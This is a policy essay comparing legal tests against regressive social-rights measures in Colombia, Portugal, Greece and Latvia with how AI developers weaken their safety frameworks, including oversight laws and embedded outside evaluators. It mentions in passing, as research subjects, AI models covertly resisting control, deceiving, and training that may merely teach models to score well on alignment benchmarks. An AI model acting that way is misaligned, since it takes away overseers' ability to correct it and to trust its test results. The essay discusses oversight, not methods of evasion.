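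The claimant in *Sentencia C-271/21* had argued that a State cannot reduce protection at all once it has reached a given level. The court's case law is less strict, since a shortage of resources or a country's particular circumstances may justify a backward step that is reasonable and proportionate. Torres Zúñiga (2015) sets out a similar analysis for Latin America, in which a regressive measure needs a formal law, the State bears the burden of proof, and the court then examines proportionality.

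In *Sentencia C-493/15* (2015), a ruling on a budget law and the right to housing, the Colombian judges required the authorities to show that the step back advanced other constitutional rights. This is close to the Covenant's requirement to justify a measure by reference to all the rights it protects. The judges also apply the presumption against such steps more strictly when a measure affects vulnerable people.

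Any Colombian citizen can use these rules to challenge a law directly, and anyone the law has harmed can use them in an individual complaint called a *tutela*. In a case about new conditions for disability pensions, the Corte Constitucional (2009) noted that judges hearing such complaints had refused to apply the conditions to particular people. A court can therefore protect someone from a backward step without striking down the law.

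The court applied its test again on 25 March 2026, in *Sentencia C-063/26* (2026). Colombian employers pay into family compensation funds, which provide cash subsidies and social programmes for workers and their families. A 1993 law requires the funds to spend 5 or 10 per cent of this money on health insurance for people who cannot afford contributions. Mario Roberto Molano López argued that this requirement was a backward step for workers because it left less money for their own benefits.

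The judges had upheld the deduction in 1997 without examining whether it was regressive. In 2026 they accepted that the law had changed where the money went, but found that it had not lowered the protection of workers' families, because the legislature had repeatedly expanded and strengthened the family subsidy. Even if the subsidy would have grown more without the deduction, that would mean the deduction had slowed progress, not that it had reduced existing protection.

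The judges added that the deduction would be constitutional even if it were regressive. Congress had explained, when it created the scheme in 1993 and developed it in 2002, that it wanted to extend social protection to people the existing system excluded, and the judges found the measure reasonable and proportionate given that aim. So the State met its burden with reasons it had recorded when it passed the laws, and the ruling did not change the test.

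The money went to another social right rather than to reducing a deficit, so this was not an austerity cut, and the case is weak evidence of how the presumption would hold up in a fiscal crisis. Duarte Martínez (2023), in *El Estado social de derecho expósito*, doubts that the court can be relied on to protect social rights. He argues that the judges promoted regression in those rights in two rulings, from 2012 and 2015, and connects this with concern for the sustainability of public finances. If he is right, a presumption against the legislature offers little protection when the judges share its priorities.

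### The tests and the results

| Case | Starting presumption | Burden | Weight given to alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg on Portuguese pensions, 2013 | The legislature's choice stands unless manifestly unreasonable | Light for the State, which did not have to show that it had studied alternatives | None | Complaints inadmissible |
| European Committee on Greek pensions, 2012 | No presumption against reductions | The State must establish necessity and efforts to protect vulnerable people | Failure to study them counted against the State | Violation |
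| Latvia's pension cuts, 2009 | Wide freedom for the legislature | Parliament must justify its aim and show that it considered milder measures | Decisive | Cuts void, with full repayment |
| Colombia's family subsidy, 2026 | Backward steps are unconstitutional unless justified | The authorities must give sufficient reasons | Part of the proportionality review | Law upheld |

The starting presumption does not predict these results well. The State won in Colombia, where the presumption against it was strictest, and lost in Greece and Latvia, where the reviewing body did not presume against it. The Latvian judges cited a European Court of Human Rights judgment against Poland for the rule that a court must respect the legislature's freedom unless its action evidently has no reasonable justification. They still examined the government's preparation in detail and struck the law down.

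Latvia's 10 per cent cut is fairly close to the 10.7 per cent that Santos Januário lost. Both governments were receiving international loans, and both planned to end the cuts after about three years. Latvia's cut failed because the alternatives had not been properly studied, which would not have mattered in Strasbourg. The cases also differed in that Portugal had spared public pensions below €600 a month, and Latvia's constitution contains a right to social security. Even so, Latvia's cut would probably have been upheld in Strasbourg, at least for a pensioner who still had enough to live on.

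The wording of the Strasbourg test matters because a rule that accepts any choice with a reasonable foundation leaves judges little room to ask about alternatives. But the wording is itself deferential, so it is hard to separate the effect of the test from that of the judges' attitude. National courts were also not always stricter than international bodies. Greece's Council of State accepted the cuts of 2010 and 2011, while the European Committee demanded evidence from Greece.

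These cases support the narrower conclusion that, whatever the formal presumption, a government that did not study the effects and alternatives will lose if judges require it to show that it did. But Greece and Latvia had so little evidence that they would probably have lost even if they had only needed to produce some. The cases do not show how the same bodies would treat a government with a short, unconvincing memo, for which the difference between producing evidence and persuading the judges would matter.

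With a few more weeks and a costed comparison of the options, Latvia's government might have been able to keep a 10 per cent cut that spared the smallest pensions, provided it promised to repay the money. Good preparation alone would not have saved the whole law, because the repayment rule would still have applied.

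## How AI developers may change their safety commitments today

An AI developer can usually weaken a safety commitment with only the approval of its own management or board, because the commitment is in a document the company wrote for itself. By contrast, Latvia's government needed an act of parliament to cut pensions, and judges could then ask what alternatives it had studied. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require AI developers to explain changes to their safety commitments.

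### What a safety framework promises

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, traces developers' safety frameworks to a proposal METR made in 2023. The first company adopted a framework that September, and METR later counted twelve. In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a threshold for that capability and tests whether its models have reached it. If a model has, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further.

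OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

OpenAI itself decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. A developer can therefore weaken its safeguards either by rewriting its safety framework or by applying the same wording less strictly. Outsiders can detect a rewrite by comparing the two versions, but they will have trouble detecting a less strict application. Similarly, a housing shortage is harder to prove than the repeal of a housing law.

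### Who approves a change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December. In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties.

| | Who decides | Duty to publish reasons | Duty to consult outsiders | Notice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
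| Anthropic's policy | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, only to record the differences | None beyond the trust | On or before the day the change takes effect |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | No | None | No deadline |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Management, in a process that the legal department oversees | Yes, for material changes | None | Within 30 days after the change |

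Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, but does not need its agreement. The Trust is the closest thing to an outside participant in the process. Anthropic may also publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so the public may have no chance to object beforehand.

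In practice Anthropic usually gives reasons. For example, all staff with regular clearance used to receive its unredacted risk reports, but version 3.4 requires only that at least 200 employees receive them. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It also responds to some criticism after publishing a change. According to Anthropic (2026), readers found two unclear passages in version 3.0, and the company clarified both five weeks later. But it could stop explaining its changes without breaching the revision clause.

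Two other parts of Anthropic's policy come closer to a rule against going backwards. The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Its risk reports, which appear every three to six months, must describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards and how those changes affect overall risk. The company should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. These promises cover goals and daily practice, but the board can change the policy that contains them.

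OpenAI's chief executive has more personal control over the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the leadership can decide without the group. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions and the board can reverse them, but the framework does not require the board to approve them in advance.

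The governance framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators, sets a stricter procedure for changing it. OpenAI presents material changes to that same committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes its justifications. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and covers practices that go beyond current law. OpenAI can therefore change its more ambitious promises with less explanation than it must give for changing those it made to meet legal requirements.

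OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August 2026, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the revision the same day, and also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs.

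The timing of the rewrite matters because a model was approaching the level at which the 2025 rules could require a halt. But OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became that capable, and expensive new monitoring does not suggest a retreat. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, said the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI thought developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of a certain type. If it adopts that as a binding rule, the new framework may well be stricter than the old one.

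Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is the company's fourth version in two years. Frontier Risk reviewed the changes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and considers the new version an improvement overall, partly because it raises the security standard for models that people could misuse. But the reviewer calls the new governance section "thin" and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. The company promises on its *Frontier Safety* web page to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so it decides when to do so unless a law does.

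### When a rival releases a system without safeguards

A developer may doubt that its safeguards do much good if anybody can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI included a clause for this situation in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it must then meet three conditions:

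- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose OpenAI trains a model to refuse dangerous biology questions, monitors how people use it, and checks the identity of anyone who wants fuller access. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose only safeguard is refusing such questions. OpenAI could drop the identity checks and keep the monitoring, provided it announced the change and concluded that the overall risk would hardly rise.

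The first condition is easier to meet the worse the rival behaves, because a would-be attacker whom OpenAI turns away can already use the rival's model. If a third company reasoned the same way, safety standards across most of the industry could fall to slightly above those of its weakest member. The third condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the weakest but does not prevent that decline. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, although the duty to share information would give outsiders something to check.

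The clause may also be avoidable. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary decision, without the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause that allows it to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework has no such clause. Under that document, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards. OpenAI could change or remove the clause when it rewrites the Preparedness Framework.

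Anthropic's current policy promises to delay its own work only in two competitive situations, rather than promising strong safeguards with an exception for careless rivals. Both situations involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection, again delaying if necessary.

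Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, so Anthropic has not promised to delay in what is probably the most dangerous situation. It does say it would strongly consider pausing even where no commitment applies. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its competitors create similar risks anyway, it must explain this in its risk report. It must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These requirements make the reasoning more visible than OpenAI's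 ordinary route does, but everyone who approves the report belongs to Anthropic's own governance structure.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic introduced the current rules about competitors in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and they replaced a much firmer commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

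Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic intends to work towards the recommendations, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also states that the goals in its roadmap are not "hard commitments".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it promises is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading States could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models systematically, and publish the findings with outside review. It could complete all these substantial measures, find that its security was still inadequate, and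 continue without breaking its policy, whereas the old commitment would have required it to pause.

Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which no company acting alone can produce the result that all of them want. It argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

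The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does not remove a danger that its competitors are also creating, and a company that falls far behind will probably have less influence on how others behave. But Anthropic could have made a much narrower change by keeping the promise to pause and adding an exception for a confirmed release by a careless rival, as OpenAI had done the year before. Instead, it gave up the general promise before any competitor had forced it to choose.

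Every other developer can use the same reasoning, and if each refuses to bind itself until the others do, none will. Anthropic's conditional commitments are meant to help with this, since a company that shows it takes safety seriously gives Anthropic a reason to do the same. But the commitment to match safer competitors requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so a single secretive company could prevent it from ever applying.

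Anthropic's chief executive has argued that one company's example can change an industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose a company for its responsible practices and its competitors then copy those practices. If the effect is as strong as he believes, a firm promise to pause set a valuable example, and the case for dropping it is weaker. However, he acknowledges that the effect works better for a company in the lead, which supports Anthropic's worry about falling behind.

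Not all of the rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic introduced the regular risk reports and the roadmap at the same time, and it later gave the trust power to request outside reviews. Whether the rewrite counts as a step backward depends partly on whether one looks at the promise that was removed or at the whole package, as with the Argentine law that replaced lawsuits with accident insurance. But the promise to pause was the part that would have restrained Anthropic when safety became expensive, and more reporting does not replace it.

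On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, despite the change, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence that Anthropic will still accept some commercial cost for safety. But the pause is voluntary, and Amodei only hopes to formalize the company's recent steps over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can end them without amending its policy.

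### Laws that require an explanation

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's governance framework repeats this deadline almost exactly. The public therefore learns the reasons after the decision, and possibly after the change has taken effect.

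Under the Act, a developer that changes its framework only has to publish its reasons. It does not have to show that it considered alternatives or that the change leaves people equally safe, and no official has to approve the change. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer publishes no justification, but the Act sets no standard for judging whether a published one is adequate. A developer also risks a penalty if it breaks its own framework, so one that expects to fall short may find it less risky to weaken the commitment first and publish an explanation.

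OpenAI's handling of persuasion shows that publishing a reason may achieve little by itself. The first version of its Preparedness Framework had a Critical threshold for models persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their natural interests. In April 2025, before California's SB 53 existed, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and that its usage rules would still prohibit political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society also had to respond, but did not think that let OpenAI "off the hook". Readers could compare the two positions, but OpenAI did not have to answer him, and SB 53 would not have required it to.

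SB 53 also may not cover the most important commitments. Anthropic addresses the Act's requirements in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI designates its governance framework as the one the Act requires. If Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy but left its compliance document unchanged, it could argue that the Act did not require it to justify the change. A regulator might reply that the two documents describe a single system. This argument would be easier to make against OpenAI, which states that its two frameworks "together describe" its practices.

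The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory that changes its safety framework must record how and why, and send the full updated framework to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, within five business days. The public may get only a summary.

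Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. OpenAI has committed to write a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed its own. Because the code requires signatories to keep systemic risks at an acceptable level, the AI Office can question a weaker framework even if the developer has explained it well. However, the code does not specifically test the reasons for the change, so a developer could drop a safeguard for a poor reason and still comply if its remaining protection were adequate.

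New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely. Under both laws, developers must publish a justification within 30 days of materially modifying a framework, but neither law sets a test that the justification must meet. The RAISE Act also creates a state office to oversee developers. The office could press a company that gives a poor explanation, but developers do not need its permission to change a framework.

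Congress could override, or pre-empt, both state laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. A presidential order cannot itself repeal a state law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were still organizing their compliance with SB 53 in mid-2026. If Congress overrode the state laws without imposing an equivalent duty, developers would have to explain their changes mainly to European regulators.

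A federal law could also do more than the state laws. Amodei proposes legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and audits with evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of development. Statutory speed limits would restrict developers more than any duty to give reasons, because a company could not relax them by rewriting its own framework.

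## Whether a burden-shifting test could govern weakened AI safety commitments

Nobody seems to have proposed that an AI developer be presumed in the wrong when it weakens a safety commitment unless it can justify the change, as a State is under the Covenant. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest. It proposes that developers list every material change to their safety frameworks and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Readers would then know what had changed, but the developer would not have to justify the change.

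Zhu's list would help with the first stage of the Covenant's test, showing that a backward step has occurred. Part of the second stage, justifying that step, appears in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) by Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. The proposal would place outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify or falsify the companies' safety claims. Combining the two ideas into a rule like the Covenant's would be new, and the case for it is an untested argument.

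### The argument and its first three premises

The argument has five premises:

1. A published commitment sets a baseline on which other people rely.
2. The developer holds most of the evidence about whether lowering the baseline is safe.
3. Commercial pressure makes it likely that developers will sometimes weaken commitments for bad reasons.
4. Somebody competent can judge the reasons.
5. The protection gained outweighs the incentive to promise less.

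If all five are true, a developer that weakens a commitment should have to persuade an outside judge that it had good reason, and should lose if the judge is undecided.

People rely on safety frameworks. A legislator may decide that a law can wait because companies have already promised to test their models, and an engineer may join the company with the firmest promises. Developers reserve the right to change their frameworks. Anthropic, for example, had long warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, so careful readers had notice before February 2026, when it gave up its promise to pause. Even with such notice, readers can expect a company to have a good reason for the change. Parliaments can change pension laws too, and courts in Portugal and Latvia still protected people who had planned around them. Reliance is much weaker where the company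 calls something a goal from the start.

Some promises are too informal to make good baselines. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on X to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the programme that followed in November far more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Altman's post resembles a promise in a minister's speech, so the test should probably cover only safety frameworks and other formal policies, although that would exclude one of the most visible recent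 retreats.

Developers hold most of the evidence. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted version of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. He accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A member of the public who objects to a weaker safeguard will get even less information than the committee did. If objectors had to prove their case, the company would win almost every dispute.

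The developer may not have good evidence either. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. If a developer had to prove that its models were safe before changing any of its rules, it might never be able to change them, even the ones everybody agreed were bad.

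This is a serious problem for a general safety rule, but less so for a rule about changes to commitments. The developer would need to show only that the new commitment protects people about as well as the old one, or that better protection elsewhere justifies the loss. It could compare two testing schedules, for example, without a complete theory of how AI might go wrong.

The premise about commercial pressure has some indirect support. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports an argument that investors and suppliers of computing power will not tolerate commitments that impede returns. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 existing commitments that had changed materially. Of these, 230, or 75 per cent, had become weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, so the 230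 made up slightly under half of all changes.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change from the developer's own account of the revision. Where developers had given such an account, they did not clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate one threshold for automated AI research. It later removed the figure and described the capability levels as "sharpened" in its announcement. The percentages are rough, because AI models did much of the classifying and no other person did it independently of Zhu.

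A weaker commitment may be better than the one it replaces. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that some changes may reflect learning that the original commitments were poorly calibrated, and finds that outsiders struggle to distinguish these changes from real weakening when the company gives no reasons. This is a good argument against assuming bad faith, but not against placing the burden of proof on the company, because a company that has learned something can explain what it learned and show the evidence.

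### Treaty duties and company promises

Unlike a State that has joined the Covenant, a developer can rewrite its own commitments alone. The presumption against backward steps also rests partly on the State's promise to make progress, and developers have made no general promise to keep raising their standards. A similar presumption for AI would have to rest on other people's reliance and the developer's control of the evidence. Those are weaker grounds, and it would be hard to argue that developers already have a duty to justify weakening their commitments, so somebody would have to create one.

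Legislators could most easily adopt a burden-shifting test by building on the laws that already make developers explain changes to their frameworks. They would need to set a standard for the explanation and decide who applies it. A developer could also write the test into its own framework, but the board that adopted the clause could delete it. Applying the test to the clause's own removal, and delaying that removal by, say, six months, would help by giving the public time to object. The clause would also have some legal force, until the developer changed it, if California's law covered the framework.

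No body with the standing of a court reviews changes to AI safety commitments, but the UN Committee is not a court either, and it seldom applies its own test. Its presumption made a difference in the Madrid housing case, where the Committee had to decide for one side. An evaluator of AI commitments would similarly need to decide whether each weakened commitment was justified. If it could publish general remarks instead, the developer would have little reason to supply evidence.

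### Which conditions carry over

| Covenant condition | Counterpart for an AI developer | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Study of alternatives | Dated papers comparing the change with keeping the safeguard, adding staff or delaying a release | Good |
| Time limit | The old commitment returns on a set date unless the developer justifies the change again | Good |
| Minimum core | A short list of safeguards that the developer may not drop | Good |
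| Independent review | An outside evaluator with access to internal evidence | Good |
| Justification by all the Covenant rights | Better protection elsewhere | Partial |
| Necessity and proportionality | No realistic option would do less harm, and the gain outweighs the added risk | Partial |
| Participation | Public notice and time to comment before the change | Partial |
| Acquired rights | Longer notice for customers who signed contracts in reliance on the commitment | Partial |
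| Maximum available resources | A duty to spend everything possible on safety | Poor |
| Non-discrimination | Equal protection for different groups of people | Poor |

A time limit may suit AI better than public spending, because developers often change their frameworks when models, tests and rivals have changed, and these will probably change again within a year. The Portuguese judges' demand for better evidence at each renewal would also be appropriate for a company that keeps extending a temporary exception.

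A protected core might include testing before release whether models can help people make biological weapons, and guarding the most dangerous models against theft. Someone outside the company should decide what the core includes. Anthropic's old promise to pause was about as close to a core commitment as the industry had, and Anthropic removed it unilaterally.

Just as a State may restrict one right to protect another, a developer could defend weakening a safeguard by showing that this frees staff for a more important one. Letting the developer cite every benefit of AI would be risky, because it could then defend nearly any relaxation by saying that faster progress will cure diseases. But some safeguards do direct harm, such as a biological weapons filter that repeatedly blocks requests from vaccine researchers. The developer should be able to count that harm if it can document the blocked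 requests.

Unlike a State, a company has never undertaken to use the maximum of its available resources for people's rights. If that standard were applied strictly to the largest AI developers, they could almost never justify weakening a safety commitment, because they could almost always move more money from research to safety. The test need only require a developer that cites cost to state the amount and compare it with what it spends on the model concerned. A developer could not then call a safeguard unaffordable if it would add one per cent to the cost of a training run.

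A catastrophe caused by AI would threaten almost everybody, so the ban on discrimination matters much less for AI safety commitments than for benefit cuts. It could still apply to a few changes. If a company stopped checking whether its safeguards work in Swahili but kept checking them in English, people harmed through misuse in Swahili would have a fair complaint.

### Useless safeguards and careless rivals

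Suppose a developer drops a filter because tests show that other safeguards block every dangerous request it catches. Nobody loses any protection, just as patients lose nothing when a health ministry buys the same medicines for less. Arguably, then, the developer has taken no backward step and has nothing to justify.

But the developer would be the one to decide whether the filter was useless. If useless safeguards fell outside the rule, a company could avoid review by calling a safeguard useless, and an objector would have to prove otherwise without seeing the tests. It would be safer to let any material cut to a commitment's text trigger the rule and treat uselessness as a justification. A company with good test evidence that a safeguard was useless could then meet its burden in a page or two. Zhu's definition of a material change would work as the trigger, since it covers changes to a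 commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequences, but not mere rewording.

A rival's release is a harder case. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could result in "a world that is less safe", as PC Gamer quoted it. A rival's release resembles an emergency in that the company did not choose it, but competition is normal in the industry. If every strong release by a competitor counted as an emergency, the exception would apply all the time, and a developer that invoked it would often give another company grounds to do the same.

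If a rival releases a model that gives anyone detailed weapons advice, refusing to give the same advice protects people less than it did, and the developer may have a case for relaxing that particular safeguard. The release does not make testing for other dangers less useful. The developer may also fear losing customers, but that is a commercial concern, and the Covenant's rule that savings alone do not justify a cut suggests that it would not justify weakening a safety commitment.

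An exception based on a rival's release should therefore cover only the safeguards that the release has made less effective, and should end when the rival fixes its model. The developer could act at once if waiting would be dangerous, but should submit its evidence within a few weeks. This is stricter than OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, which lets OpenAI be the judge.

Some people will find this test too strict for the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a careful company falls so far behind that it loses its influence, which could harm safety. But the company would have to show that the safeguard it wants to weaken had slowed it down, and that keeping its place would reduce overall risk by more than weakening the safeguard would increase it. A general claim that responsible companies should lead would not be enough, because every company can make it.

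### Who could judge the reasons

By late 2026 outside evaluators were working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a September pledge quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" among their tasks. This is close to the job the test requires, but a company can weaken a commitment and then adhere fully to the weaker version. As Zhu points out, an auditor who reads only the current framework accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

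Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

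METR has shown that it can assess a developer's written case and disagree with part of it. METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated AI research, and then an update, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines discussed in the update. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that can do this could probably also question a developer's reason for raising a threshold.

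Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it has no authority Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Its public disagreement with Anthropic partly answers the worry about ties, but not the one about authority. Authority matters more here than in ordinary testing because METR would be acting as a judge, and it would have a reason to avoid ruling against Anthropic if Anthropic could dismiss it.

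Funding raises a similar difficulty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on all large developers would remove the direct payment while still paying evaluators.

OpenAI gave its evaluators narrower tasks. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out two of the agreements, and Mowshowitz quotes terms from the others.

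| Evaluator at OpenAI | Scope | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months examining whether models covertly resist control in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a further assessment of monitoring has preliminary agreement | The first phase covers only that run |
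| Transluce | Six weeks reviewing selected tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI decides on any further access and may request redactions; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these tasks includes judging a change to OpenAI's safety framework. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a particular obstacle, because OpenAI's most demanding commitments apply to models still in development. Transluce could not tell the public its findings about such a model, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive them in full. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it is a poor starting point for an organization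 that would judge changes to the framework.

Access to employees and internal messages also matters. An evaluator can test a model without reading office messages, but may need them to judge a company's reasons. If managers lengthened a testing interval to meet a release date, they are more likely to have said so in a message than in the formal paper. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

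The agreements do suit a burden of proof in one respect, because they let assessors disclose gaps in the evidence. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions, or OpenAI's refusal to confirm something, limited its conclusions. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Under the proposed test, missing evidence would count against the developer, rather than leaving the conclusion open as it does in an ordinary assessment. OpenAI could still keep a document secret, but it would risk losing the right to make its change.

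Cotra's worry about immature science also applies to evaluators, who may be unable to say whether a new safeguard reduces the chance of losing control of an AI system by a tenth or by half. But many of the test's questions are simpler. An evaluator can find out whether the company studied alternatives, when it did so, and whether its own data support the reason it gave. Latvia's judges did not need to settle the economics of pensions to see that the government had not reviewed the proposals in front of it.

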